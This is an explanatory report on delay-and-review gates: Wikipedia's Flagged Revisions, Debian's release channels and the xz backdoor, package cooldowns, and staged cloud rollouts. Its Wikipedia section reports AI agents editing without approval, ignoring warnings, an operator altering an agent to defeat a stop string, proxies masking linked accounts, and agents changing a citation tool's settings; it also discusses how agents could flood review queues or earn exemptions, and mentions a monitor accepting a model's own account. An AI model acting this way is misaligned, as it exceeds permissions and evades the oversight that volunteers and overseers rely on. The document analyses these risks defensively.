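Twenty-four language editions had adopted Flagged Revisions, and Tran and colleagues studied the 17 that had enough data. They ranged from German and Russian to Interlingua, a constructed language. Each edition had switched the software on at a known date, so the researchers compared the 12 months before it with the 12 months after.

They used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before a change and another after it. For each measure *Y*, the model was:

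*Y* = β₀ + β*w* × *time* + β₁ × *on* + β₂ × *on* × *time* + ε

Here *time* counts the months from adoption, and *on* is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards. The term β*w* gives each edition its own underlying trend, β₁ is the sudden change at adoption, β₂ is the change in trend afterwards, and ε is the variation not explained by the model.

The researchers counted an edit as low-quality if another editor reverted it, returning the article to an earlier state. They measured the number of low-quality edits that had been visible to the public, the total number of low-quality edits, their share of all edits, and the total number of edits of any kind. They expressed each measure in standard deviations, based on how much it normally varied within that edition, so that small editions counted as much as large ones. The table shows the sudden change in each measure at adoption.

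| Contributors | Reverted edits that the public could see | All reverted edits | Share of edits reverted | Total edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without accounts | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.63 |
| Making first edits from a new account | −1.76 | +0.02 | +0.10 | About 0 |
| Returning, with accounts | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.32 |

Holding edits for review achieved its main purpose, as far fewer bad edits from newcomers and people without accounts became visible to readers. The falls were about 1.8 standard deviations. That is very large, because a measure that stayed at one level for a year and then dropped to another would have changed by exactly 2. These figures don't show what percentage of bad edits still became visible.

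The prospect of review does not appear to have made contributors more careful. The share of edits that others reverted barely changed among the two groups whose edits had to wait. The number of reverted edits from people without accounts fell, but this result passed only the looser of the study's two statistical tests.

People without accounts also made fewer edits in total. Tran and colleagues write that this drop fails the stricter test, although the p-value they report, 0.003, is below their stated threshold of 0.00625. First-time editors with accounts made about as many edits as before, and no change in trend was statistically significant for any group or measure.

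To find out whether delay drove newcomers away, the researchers followed almost two million people who first edited within 90 days before or after adoption, and checked whether each returned for another session within 60 days. Among registered newcomers whose first edits never became public, the modelled return rate was 67% before adoption and 2% lower afterwards. This drop also passed only the looser test.

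### How far to trust the comparison

The editions adopted the software at different times, so a single event affecting all of Wikipedia is unlikely to explain the results. But their communities chose to adopt it, and the study has no comparison group of editions that didn't. If editors on several editions also began a campaign against vandalism in the month their edition adopted the software, the model's estimate of the software's effect would include the effects of those campaigns.

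The study could also miss moderate side effects. In simulations, its method detected a sudden change of 0.4 standard deviations at least 80% of the time. The estimated fall in everyone's edits was smaller, at 0.32, so a real loss of that size could easily have gone undetected. The study didn't measure how many hours volunteers spent reviewing, or follow editions beyond the first year.

A revert is also an imperfect sign of poor quality, because editors sometimes remove good work. More importantly for AI agents, the measure misses any error that nobody notices. If a reviewer approves an edit that wrongly gives a tourist tax as 6%, and nobody corrects it, the study counts the edit as good.

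### Two hours in German, thirteen days in Russian

The averages combine very different waits. At the time of the study, German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights, and the median wait for an edit from someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. A contributor who corrected the tourist tax there might check the article for a week, see the old figure and conclude that nobody wanted the help. The software doesn't tell contributors when a reviewer approves or rejects their edit.

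Readers also have to wait for good corrections, because review holds them back along with vandalism. Leaving a 5% tax rate uncorrected for thirteen more days would do little harm, but leaving up an outdated warning about a medicine could do a lot.

Edits in English Wikipedia's queue rarely waited more than a day or two as of February 2025, according to its help page. On 19 February 2026, the queue was empty. About 9,000 people, including administrators, could review the edits, but the queue covers relatively few articles. Wikipedia's *Template:Pending Changes backlog*, which displays the queue's length, labels 18 waiting pages a "very high" backlog. So the short waits don't show that the same volunteers could check every article.

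The software is another obstacle to wider use. MediaWiki's *Extension:FlaggedRevs* page calls it "very clunky" and advises against using it on live sites. No Wikimedia site has installed it since 2014.

### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

In early March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began writing and editing English Wikipedia articles, mostly about AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude. Gizmodo reported that an editor blocked it for running unapproved bot scripts.

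Editors also posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude and stop the agent. It worked once but failed a few days later, and an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The string, like a stop button, depended on the agent's own software, but the block on the account continued to work.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings while making AI-generated edits to various articles. They blocked it too. ForkLog reports that Ellia Lebleu, who had blocked the first agent, TomWikiAssist, considered it lucky that TomWikiAssist had worked openly.

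English Wikipedia tightened its AI rules on 20 March. Its earlier guideline had only prohibited generating whole articles with AI. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains that editors may still use AI to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the AI adds no content. MediaPost's *Wikipedia Bans Most AI-Generated Content, Advertisers May Benefit* reports that translation is another exception and that German Wikipedia had restricted some uses of AI in February. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reported that the English ban was still in force in October.

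There is no public sign that English Wikipedia has approved or trialed an AI agent. In June, cofounder Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough". In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he suggests that agents could instead alert editors to news they might miss. Agents used this way would not need permission to edit.

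In October, the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying the edits were not on pages that general readers see. Most were tests in sandboxes, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation thought these changes were meant to make the tool fetch data from other sites. Flagged Revisions usually covers only articles, so it probably would not have stopped the agents' edits.

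### Agents in a queue built for people

Flagged Revisions would hide an agent's edit just as it hides a person's if the agent has no account or a new one. It should therefore hide bad edits by agents as successfully as it hides those by people, as long as reviewers can keep up and recognise what is wrong.

An agent can submit more edits than reviewers can read, as with pull requests on GitHub. At 20 edits a minute, it would make 28,800 edits a day. Checking each for 30 seconds would take 240 hours, or a full working day for 30 people. If it edited a different protected article each time, it could push English Wikipedia's queue past the "very high" mark in under a minute. Slower agents can still overwhelm a small community. Fortune (2026) reports that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits on a largely dormant German programming wiki in roughly two months, or about 250 a day.

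People discouraged by the wait may stop contributing, which shortens the queue. Agents have no such reason to stop, so the study's finding that participation changed little doesn't show how many edits agents would submit. Agents could also cause longer delays that drive away human contributors who would have accepted a two-hour wait.

Reviewers may also find an agent's mistakes harder to spot than vandalism, which is often obvious at a glance. An AI model can write a plausible sentence and cite a source that doesn't support it. To catch that, a reviewer has to open the source, which takes much longer than the quick check the guideline describes.

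Another gap is that German Wikipedia automatically exempts editors' changes from review once they have made 300 edits and met certain other conditions. An agent making ten harmless edits a day would reach 300 in a month. That many acceptable edits are some evidence of a person's commitment and judgement, but they take an agent almost no effort, and its operator can change the model or its instructions the next day.

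The bot process approves a task after a trial, so reviewers don't have to read every edit. This suits a program that applies the same rule to each page, but most of what an AI agent could add to an encyclopedia depends on context. Fifty good edits about football clubs are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a disputed war. A community that wanted to try agents could approve one narrow task at a time, require a new trial whenever the model changes, and limit how many edits each operator may have waiting. It would need to know which accounts belong to the same operator to enforce that limit. HermeneuticMind connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. A determined operator could use them to make several accounts look unrelated.

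## Debian and the xz backdoor: what release channels caught

On German Wikipedia, an account can skip review after a few hundred harmless edits. The xz attacker also gained trust first, by doing useful work for more than two years on xz, a small file-compression program, and becoming one of its maintainers. The attacker then published a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. xz is part of Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from many separately developed programs. Debian passes new versions through a series of release channels. The malicious version reached the first two, but an engineer discovered it long before it could reach the stable channel.

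### From unstable to testing to stable

Debian distributes software in packages, whose maintainers upload new versions to the unstable channel. People who use unstable get them first and accept that some will be broken. A program called britney then selects which versions to copy to the testing channel, where Debian prepares its next stable release.

A new version normally has to spend 10, 5 or 2 days in unstable before moving to testing, depending on the urgency its uploader declared. The wait gives users of unstable time to find release-critical bugs, which are bugs of the three most severe grades. Debian keeps a version out of testing if it has a new bug of this kind.

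Automatic checks run during the same period. Under Debian's freeze policy, the project's own machines must have built the package, and the new version must not cause new failures in the automatic tests. Versions that pass their tests can move sooner.

Debian's *A short introduction to migrations* explains that britney mainly blocks a version for being worse than the one it would replace. If both have the same fault, the new version can generally migrate, since blocking it would not protect users of testing from that fault. Britney then runs a trial migration to check whether any other package would become impossible to install. If a new version of a library would break a calendar program, for example, the library cannot migrate until the calendar program can migrate with it. The release team can overrule these checks, but an ordinary migration needs no human approval.

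Debian added another check in May 2026. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that britney now blocks new packages that cannot be reproduced and existing packages that stop being reproducible. A package is reproducible if a second, independent build from the same source code gives an identical result. A difference between the builds can reveal tampering. In a follow-up message, Gevers said that maintainers could ask for exceptions.

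According to Debian's *Lifecycle Overview*, testing becomes the new stable release roughly every two years. Before that happens, Debian slows down changes in stages, which it calls a freeze. This was the plan for Debian 13:

| Stage | Start in 2025 | Wait before testing | Suitable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition and toolchain freeze | 15 March | 2, 5 or 10 days | Nothing large or disruptive |
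| Soft freeze | 15 April | 10 days | Small, targeted fixes |
| Hard freeze | 15 May | 20 days, or until the release team approves | Small, targeted fixes |
| Full freeze | Date set later | Until the release team approves | Fixes that meet increasingly strict criteria |

No software enforces the limits on content in the first stage, so they depend on maintainers' cooperation. By the full freeze, nothing enters testing without approval. Reviewers then compare the proposed version with the one in testing, not with the previous upload, so a maintainer can't hide a large change by splitting it into small ones. Debian released version 13 on 9 August 2025.

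### How the backdoor reached testing

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins with a harmless patch in October 2021 from someone using the name Jia Tan. Over the following months, other accounts, probably fake, complained that xz's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand over some control. Collin, who ran the project as an unpaid hobby, gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published their first release of xz.

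The attack itself took place in early 2024:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Jia Tan publishes xz 5.6.0, which contains the backdoor |
| 26 February | Debian adds it to unstable |
| 4 March | Red Hat's distributions start seeing memory errors in xz |
| 5 March | Debian moves 5.6.0 to testing |
| 9 March | Jia Tan publishes 5.6.1, with a revised backdoor |
| 27 March | Debian adds 5.6.1 to unstable |
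| 28 March | Andres Freund reports the backdoor privately, and Debian puts older code into unstable |
| 29 March | Freund announces the discovery, and the older code reaches testing |

The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on an affected machine without logging in. Freund, a database developer, had noticed odd symptoms over several weeks on machines running Debian unstable. In a test described in Freund's *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), a remote login attempt took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund at first suspected that someone had compromised only Debian's package, then traced the problem to xz itself.

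Bonaccorso (2024) wrote in Debian's *xz-utils security update* that the compromised versions had been in testing, unstable and experimental (a channel for packages not yet ready for wide use), but that no stable version was known to be affected. Red Hat announced that the backdoor had shipped in Rawhide, Fedora's development channel, and in the Fedora 40 beta.

### Why the gates missed it

Debian's migration software, Britney, moved the malicious version into testing six days after its last upload. The normal criteria did not require anyone to look for hidden code. Tests check whether a program does what its developers expect, and a program can pass them while also doing something else. Nobody had reported a release-critical bug that would have stopped the migration. Debian's own machines built the package, but from source files that already contained the malicious code.

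The reproducibility gate that Debian added in 2026 would probably not have caught the backdoor either. The gate protects against tampering during the build, but Jia Tan had tampered with the files beforehand, so a second machine building from them would have produced the same backdoor. One of Jia Tan's early, apparently harmless patches had even fixed a reproducibility problem.

Reading the project's public code history would have shown only part of the backdoor. Freund found that one portion was only in the release files, and the rest was in files that looked like test data.

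An automatic tool detected memory errors on Red Hat's systems a day before Debian moved xz to testing. The errors came from the backdoor's entry point, but Jia Tan then published what looked like a fix for an ordinary bug. A warning is much less useful if whoever caused the problem also gets to explain it, as Anthropic found when its monitor accepted Mythos 5's account of its own actions.

### What the delay contributed

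Freund reported the backdoor 33 days after its release, so even Debian's longest standard wait of ten days would not have kept it out of testing. Stable was safe because of its much longer release cycle. The next stable version, Debian 13, came out more than 16 months after the discovery. Fedora 40 was already in beta, so its release was much closer.

The delay would not have helped if nobody had used the early channels. Freund was running Debian unstable, noticed that logins took half a second longer and kept investigating. A backdoor that didn't slow logins might have lasted much longer. One discovery can't show how often channels stop such attacks, especially since nobody can count the backdoors that remain hidden.

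Delaying an attack also makes it more likely that an unrelated change will break it. In the xz case, a developer had separately proposed removing the link between xz and a component that the attack depended on, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. This would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

Jia Tan and the accounts supporting the attack tried to shorten the wait. Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora developer three days after the first malicious release. On 25 March, an account that had contributed groundwork for the backdoor asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and other accounts, otherwise unknown, backed the request. Debian accepted the new version into unstable two days later. A request to speed up promotion should therefore count for little unless it includes a reason that someone else can check.

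Users' machines treat a higher version number as an upgrade, so Debian undid the release by publishing the older code as `5.6.1+really5.4.5-1`. It also stopped building packages while it rebuilt its build machines from the stable release, in case the malicious code had reached them.

### Security fixes that cannot wait

Debian's *News for package xz-utils* shows that the older code moved from unstable to testing in one day, less than the shortest standard wait. A five-day wait would have left the backdoor in testing until 2 April. Every channel system needs a faster route for such fixes, because the delay that keeps out new faults also slows the removal of known ones.

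Debian's Security Team manages a separate route for updates to stable. It used this route in April 2025, after a researcher found a flaw in xz, unrelated to the backdoor, that could crash a program or let an attacker run code. Debian put a corrected version into unstable on 3 April. Bonaccorso's second *xz-utils security update* (2025) announced the fix for stable on 5 April. Testing received it on 9 April, four days after stable.

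Stable received a repaired build of version 5.4.1, while unstable got version 5.8.1, so stable users could fix the flaw without taking on all the changes between the two versions. Similarly, a travel company that finds a wrong tax rate in production could correct it in the running version and leave the agent's half-tested redesign in staging.

Users of Debian's testing release get new features earlier than stable users do, but sometimes wait longer for security fixes. Debian describes security updates for testing as "irregular and unreliable", and its Security Team does not manage them.

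An attacker could also abuse a fast route. The uploader chooses the urgency level in unstable, so a malicious maintainer could choose the highest, though the change would still have to wait two days. For stable, a team that didn't write the change makes the decision, which offers better protection than relying on the uploader's claim of urgency.

### Waiting periods in npm, pnpm and other tools

Programmers also get packages from public registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. A package published there is available worldwide within seconds (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). These registries have no equivalent of Debian's unstable channel.

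Automation can spread a malicious release further before anyone looks at it. GitHub's Dependabot opens pull requests that update a project's outside packages. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56.2% of configured Dependabot schedules were for daily checks. Other automation merged about 8% of Dependabot's pull requests.

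Many tools can now be set to ignore versions younger than a certain age, a feature often called a cooldown. Dependabot added one in July 2025. The package managers pnpm and Yarn followed in September, Bun in October and npm in February 2026. Python's pip added a limit based on a fixed date in January 2026 and one based on a package's age in April.

At first, users generally had to turn these features on. Some tools now apply them by default, as Nesbitt and JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* describe:

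| Tool | Default wait |
|---|---|
| npm | None |
| VS Code, for automatic extension updates | 2 hours |
| pnpm 11 and recent versions of Yarn | 1 day |
| Dependabot, for ordinary updates | 3 days |
| Renovate, for npm packages under its "best practices" settings | 3 days |
| Snyk, for automatic upgrade proposals | 21 days |

Defaults matter because few projects change them. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 of them, about 9%, adopted its delay feature in the first ten months. Among the settings that specified a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. Warnings from security-checking tools prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made solely for security reasons. Dependabot introduced its three-day default later, in July 2026.

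A waiting period can also fail without anyone noticing. One project in the study wrote `default: 4` where Dependabot required `default-days: 4`, so the setting delayed nothing. For components called GitHub Actions, Nesbitt found that Dependabot counted the wait from the date of the underlying code change. A version written 100 days ago but released yesterday would pass a seven-day wait immediately.

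A delay set in one update tool doesn't apply to packages installed another way. A project may delay Dependabot's updates, but a developer, or an AI agent working on a side task, can still install the newest version by hand. For agents, enforcing the delay on the machine or at the registry is safer than relying on a single project's settings.

### Letting urgent package fixes through

These tools face the same conflict between caution and urgency as Debian. In Willison's *5 posts tagged “dependency-cooldowns”*, the main counterargument to waiting is that delaying a security fix gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that a waiting period doesn't protect against ordinary programming mistakes that nobody notices while it lasts. Once somebody finds such a mistake, the waiting period can only delay the repair.

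The tools handle exceptions to the wait differently. Dependabot exempts security updates from its own wait and from those in pnpm and Yarn. Hex, a package manager for Elixir, lifts the wait if the installed version has a known security problem. Many tools let users list packages that never have to wait, but a package added in an emergency may stay on the list after the emergency ends. Cargo, for Rust, is testing a narrower approach in which the developer requests one exact version and the tool records that choice. The next release of the same package still has to wait.

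VS Code lets extensions from a few trusted publishers skip its delay. This makes sense if attackers mainly come from outside those companies, but it means the delay gives no protection when an insider turns malicious or someone steals a trusted publisher's credentials.

Commenters on Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026) debated how urgently users need security fixes. roc argued that AI models can quickly work out from a fix which flaw it repairs and how to exploit it, so users need the update immediately. farnz replied that attackers may take days to reach most targets. If they could probe only 1% of websites a day, a site that waited a week would have about a 7% chance of being probed. That estimate wouldn't apply to a bank, which attackers might try first, or to flaws that let an attack spread by itself.

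### How many attacks a delay would have avoided

In November 2025, developer William Woodruff reviewed ten prominent attacks on open-source software. Eight were discovered less than a week after they began, so a seven-day wait would have avoided them. *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) also quotes Woodruff's estimate that a 14-day wait would have avoided all but one. The exception must be xz, which was among the ten and went undiscovered for 33 days.

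| Length of wait | Attacks avoided, out of ten |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 8 |
| 14 days | 9 |

In this sample, doubling the wait avoided only one more attack and made users wait twice as long for ordinary bug fixes. But ten prominent attacks are a small and selective sample. It leaves out undiscovered attacks, which a short wait would be least likely to stop.

Waiting a day before installing a new release may be enough to avoid many attacks that use a stolen account. On 31 March 2026, attackers used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package. greg.heffner.live's *patch fast let it bake* says these versions were available for about three hours and the security company Socket flagged them within about six minutes. It also cites a finding by StepSecurity, another security company, that most malicious releases are discovered within 24 hours.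 mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* recommends a 24-hour delay to filter out attacks like the one on axios.

Both companies sell protection against these attacks, and counts of discovered packages overrepresent those that are easy to discover. Still, even a short delay can help. In the axios case, a project that checked for updates once a day could have installed the malicious version during those three hours, long after the first warning.

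### If everyone waits

insanitybit doubts that cooldowns would be effective, because if every user waited seven days, nobody would run the new version in the first week and the attack would begin on the eighth day. Woodruff replies that security companies, maintainers and registries have strong incentives to find malicious packages early, and that some people will always want the newest version.

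Each side is right about a different kind of attack. Socket's warning about axios came within minutes, too soon to depend on large numbers of victims. Scanners can examine a package as soon as the registry publishes it, even if every customer is waiting to install it. But they may miss an unfamiliar technique. Datadog says its scanner GuardDog and similar tools can detect a malicious package only when they have rules for the signs it contains.

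Freund found the xz backdoor because he was using the software. If everyone had waited 30 days before installing it, nobody could have noticed the slow logins during that time. A universal delay would probably still stop many crude attacks, but it could simply postpone the discovery of a carefully hidden one.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (Paterson, 2026) also objects on moral grounds that people who wait rely on others to get hacked first, and that those others may not know they are acting as testers. Woodruff answers that people who wait mainly rely on security companies, which have a financial reason to look for malware. This answer fits the axios case better than xz. Debian also depends on early users, but people who choose unstable have at least accepted a higher risk.

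Paterson would instead put the delay in the registry, with an upload queue modelled on Debian's. A new package would go to scanners, reviewers and volunteer testers for a few days before the public could install it. The queue would also alert the package's real maintainers, who could stop a release made with a stolen password. It would have been less useful against Jia Tan, who had permission to publish.

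An upload queue would still need a faster route for urgent updates, and Woodruff thinks it would be hard to take instant publishing away from programmers who are used to it. The package server gem.coop is trying a version of the idea for Ruby packages on its beta site, where users who choose a special address get new packages after a 48-hour delay, without changing their tools.

Paterson is also building a service where AI agents share written instructions for tasks such as checking exchange rates. A malicious instruction could mislead every agent that downloads it, and an agent could accidentally upload a password. Paterson considers it madness to rely on telling agents to be careful with recent uploads, and plans to hold each upload until both a moderator and the agent's owner have reviewed it.

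## Gradual rollouts at cloud companies, and the changes that skipped them

Debian's waiting periods depend on volunteers who choose to run new versions early. A cloud company runs its own servers, so it can decide how many customers get a new version and withdraw it within minutes. Amazon, Stripe and Netflix release software this way. But three of the largest outages of 2024 and 2025 involved other kinds of change: a file of detection rules, a generated list and a customer's settings. Two of these changes skipped gradual rollout, and the third passed through it before the damage showed.

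### How much harm a small share prevents

Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a minute, and a new version fails on every request it receives. Engineers need ten minutes to notice and remove it. The harm is a simple product:

harmed requests = requests per minute × share sent to the new version × share of those that fail × minutes until removal

If every request goes to the new version, 1,000,000 requests fail, compared with 10,000 if only 1% go to it. Engineers would have to react within six seconds to keep failures that low with every request going to the new version. Reaction time matters whatever percentage of requests the new version receives. Slack, the workplace messaging company, reports that many automatic rollbacks kept the impact on its customers below ten minutes.

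Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, the chance of missing it in *n* independent requests is 0.999ⁿ, or about 37% for 1,000 requests and 5% for 3,000. At 1% exposure, the large service receives 3,000 requests in three minutes. The travel company, with perhaps 2,000 bookings a day, would need 150 days. A small business therefore has to expose a larger share of its customers or rely more on the checks before release.

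A single failure also proves little, because healthy services fail occasionally. Suppose the old version fails once in 1,000 requests and the new one fails twice. By a standard calculation, each version must handle about 23,500 requests to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the two actually fail equally often. At 1% exposure, even the large service would need 24 minutes to send the new version that many requests.

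These calculations assume that the requests are independent and resemble later use. Engineers learn less from thousands of requests if they all come from the same few customers. Some faults also appear only at full scale. GitHub (2021) described an older version of its release process in which the trial stage reached at most 2% of traffic, and many problems showed up only after full release. Extra load may be one reason. If new code sends the database two queries where the old code sent one, a 2% trial adds 2% to the database's work, but the full release doubles it.

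### Checking constantly without false alarms

Engineers want to check a trial continuously so they can stop a bad version early, but repeated checks make ordinary statistical tests unreliable. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if engineers run it once, because each further check is another chance for random variation to look like a fault.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, measured the effect of repeated testing on false alarms and described the sequential test they use at Netflix instead. They simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and ran a test after each new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two common tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, compared with about five if each had been run only once per comparison. Netflix's sequential test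 raised none.

The sequential test draws a band around each version's results. One of Netflix's measures is how long a viewer waits after pressing play. For this measure, the band covers the share of plays that start within one second, within two seconds and within every other length of time. After *n* observations, it extends this far above and below the measured share:

ε = 0.85 × √((ln ln(e*n*) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) / *n*)

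Here α is the permitted probability that the true shares ever fall outside the band, however often anyone checks. The test divides α between the two versions and raises an alarm once their bands no longer overlap at some length of time.

Suppose 90% of plays start within two seconds on the old version and 80% on the new one, and Netflix accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. After 1,000 plays on each version, the bands extend 8.9 percentage points either way and still overlap, so the test continues. They separate after about 3,200 plays. A similar test that engineers could run only once would need about 880. Being able to look at any time therefore requires more data, but the engineers don't have to guess in advance when to look.

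Severe faults still show up quickly. In one Netflix release, the test detected longer waits after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped playback on several kinds of device. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older method would have taken at least 30 minutes.

The test compares the whole range of waiting times because the average may not change if most viewers wait slightly less and a few wait much longer. The test can also end with a pass, once the bands show that any remaining difference is smaller than a tolerance chosen beforehand. Without that rule, a test of a healthy version might never end.

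The method works less well for rarely used devices, because they produce little data and their tests take longer. For counts of events, such as successful plays, it also assumes that events arrive at a steady rate, which is less realistic over a long test because viewing rises and falls during the day.

### Amazon's waves

In comments to NIST, AWS (2021) reprinted an account of its release process by Clare Liguori, one of its engineers. A colleague has to review every change before it merges. After that, the process is automatic, and usually nobody watches the release.

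AWS first tests a change in several environments that resemble production. It then releases the change in waves across its Regions, which are groups of data centres in different parts of the world. AWS had 24 Regions at the time. Liguori gives this example:

| Wave | Where the change goes | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One Region with few requests | 12 hours |
| 2 | One Region with many requests | 2 to 4 hours |
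| 3 | Three Regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 Regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 5 | The remaining Regions | 2 to 4 hours |

AWS updates a quiet Region first to limit the harm from an obvious fault. It updates a busy Region next because customers there will probably use every part of the new code. Each wave starts on a single machine, or a similarly small unit, which typically handles at most 10% of the local requests. AWS waits at least an hour and then usually replaces at most a third of the machines at a time. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every Region.

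If an alarm goes off, AWS restores the previous version automatically, often before the engineer on call has started working on the problem. The single machine running the new version needs its own alarms. If it handles 10% of requests and fails on 5% of them, the overall failure rate rises by only half a percentage point, which may be too little to trigger the main alarm.

AWS can also require a minimum amount of use before a change moves on, such as 100 requests to a particular function. This makes it likely that customers have tried the new code, but a fault that affects one request in 1,000 would still go unseen about 90% of the time and have to be caught in a later wave.

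AWS doesn't start a release while an alarm is active, unless an engineer overrides the block to fix a serious problem. It also avoids releases at night and on weekends, when engineers take longer to respond. An urgent security fix goes through the same stages with shorter waits, after some of the company's most senior engineers review it.

AWS applies the same safeguards to configuration, the settings that control how a program behaves. Liguori explains that a bad setting can harm production as much as bad code can.

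### Stripe's 1,100 rollbacks

The payments company Stripe (2023) reported in its annual letter that it had deployed its core payments software 5,978 times in 2022. It automatically rolled back 1,100 of these deployments (18.4%) because they "failed to meet our acceptance criteria". Stripe didn't say how many of the rolled-back deployments contained real faults.

Some were probably false alarms. A year later, Stripe (2024) wrote that it checks each rollout against 55,000 measurements. If each measurement independently had a one-in-a-million chance of raising a false alarm during a rollout, Stripe would roll back about 5% of its healthy releases. This may be worthwhile, since a false alarm delays a release while a missed fault can stop a shop from taking payments. But Lindon and colleagues warn that false alarms also erode engineers' trust in the test and send them looking for faults that don't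 exist.

Stripe first sends changes to a mock production environment with artificial traffic, where it also checks that it can undo them. The changes then go to one production machine, and after that to 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% and larger shares of real traffic. If a measurement looks abnormal, Stripe redirects requests to machines that run an older version.

On 8 February 2024, a faulty change reached 1% of Stripe's most critical traffic. The incident lasted about six minutes, and the three businesses it affected most had 39, 15 and 12 failed payments. If failures had grown in proportion to exposure, the worst-hit business would have had about 3,900 failed payments in the same time under a full release. In a letter published in March, ten weeks into the year, Stripe called this its biggest incident of 2024 so far.

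### CrowdStrike: detection rules that went to everyone

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent its customers a small file of rules for recognising attacks, and computers that loaded the file crashed. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two releases behind the newest version of its program. That choice did not apply to rule files, which CrowdStrike sent through a faster channel to keep up with new attacks. A hospital that had chosen an older version of the program therefore still received the faulty file.

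The July rules referred to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the last input, so the program had never needed to read it. The new rules required a specific value, so the program tried to read data that wasn't there and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was designed for a program that supplied 21 inputs.

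CrowdStrike did not try the file on a small group of customers between that checker and the full release. Even a short trial would have helped, because the crash happened soon after a computer loaded the file. If the company had started with one in 10,000 of the machines that eventually crashed, about 850 would have failed before the next stage.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Many could no longer start normally to download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. A rollback may fail if it depends on the system it is meant to repair.

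Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing rule files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive the files. It also made the program check how many inputs it has before reading one.

### Cloudflare: a gradual change with an immediate effect

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and helps them block unwanted bots. On 18 November 2025, it had what its chief executive called its worst outage since 2019. The outage lasted nearly six hours, according to *The Rollback Is the Product*, a blogger's review of recent outages (paddo, 2026).

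A change to database permissions at Cloudflare made a query return duplicate rows. Cloudflare used that query to build a file for its bot detection, and the duplicates made the file too large for its traffic-handling software. The software crashed instead of rejecting the file.

Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change to one part of the database at a time. But it rebuilt the bot file every five minutes and sent each new version across its whole network, so any updated part of the database could produce a file that broke the service everywhere. At first, good and bad files alternated, depending on whether an updated part of the database answered the query, so the service recovered and then failed again. Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack.

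Cloudflare rolled out the database change in stages, but not the file it produced. To limit the harm, it would have had to send each new file to a few machines first and check that they still worked. The five minutes between files left little time for this, but a crash on loading would have shown up within seconds.

Cloudflare promised to check its own generated files as carefully as files from users, and to add more switches for turning features off quickly. As paddo points out, engineers have to build such a switch in advance, because adding one during an outage requires a release, which the outage may block. After another configuration change caused a shorter outage on 5 December, Cloudflare also committed to releasing configuration in stages, as it already did with software.

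### Azure Front Door: a fault slower than the stages

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that directs visitors to its customers' websites. It failed for about eight and a half hours on 29 October 2025, even though it already had staged releases and a saved copy of the last settings known to work.

The trigger was a series of changes to a customer's settings that Microsoft later called "valid and non-malicious". Two versions of Microsoft's control system had processed the changes and together produced incompatible data, which exposed an old fault in the servers that handle web traffic. Microsoft's tests had not covered this combination of versions.

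The staged rollout didn't catch the fault because the crash came about five minutes after a server received the data, while Microsoft waited about a minute at each stage and continued if the servers looked healthy. By the time servers crashed, the settings had reached most of the network. Because every stage had looked healthy, Microsoft's system had also saved the faulty settings as the last known good copy, so the engineers couldn't simply restore it.

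Waiting ten minutes would have revealed the crash in the test environment, before the settings reached any customers. Microsoft fixed the faults and then slowed the rollout of customer settings with more checks and longer waits. As a result, customers who correct a mistake in their own settings also have to wait longer for the correction to take effect.

### Which route an agent's change takes

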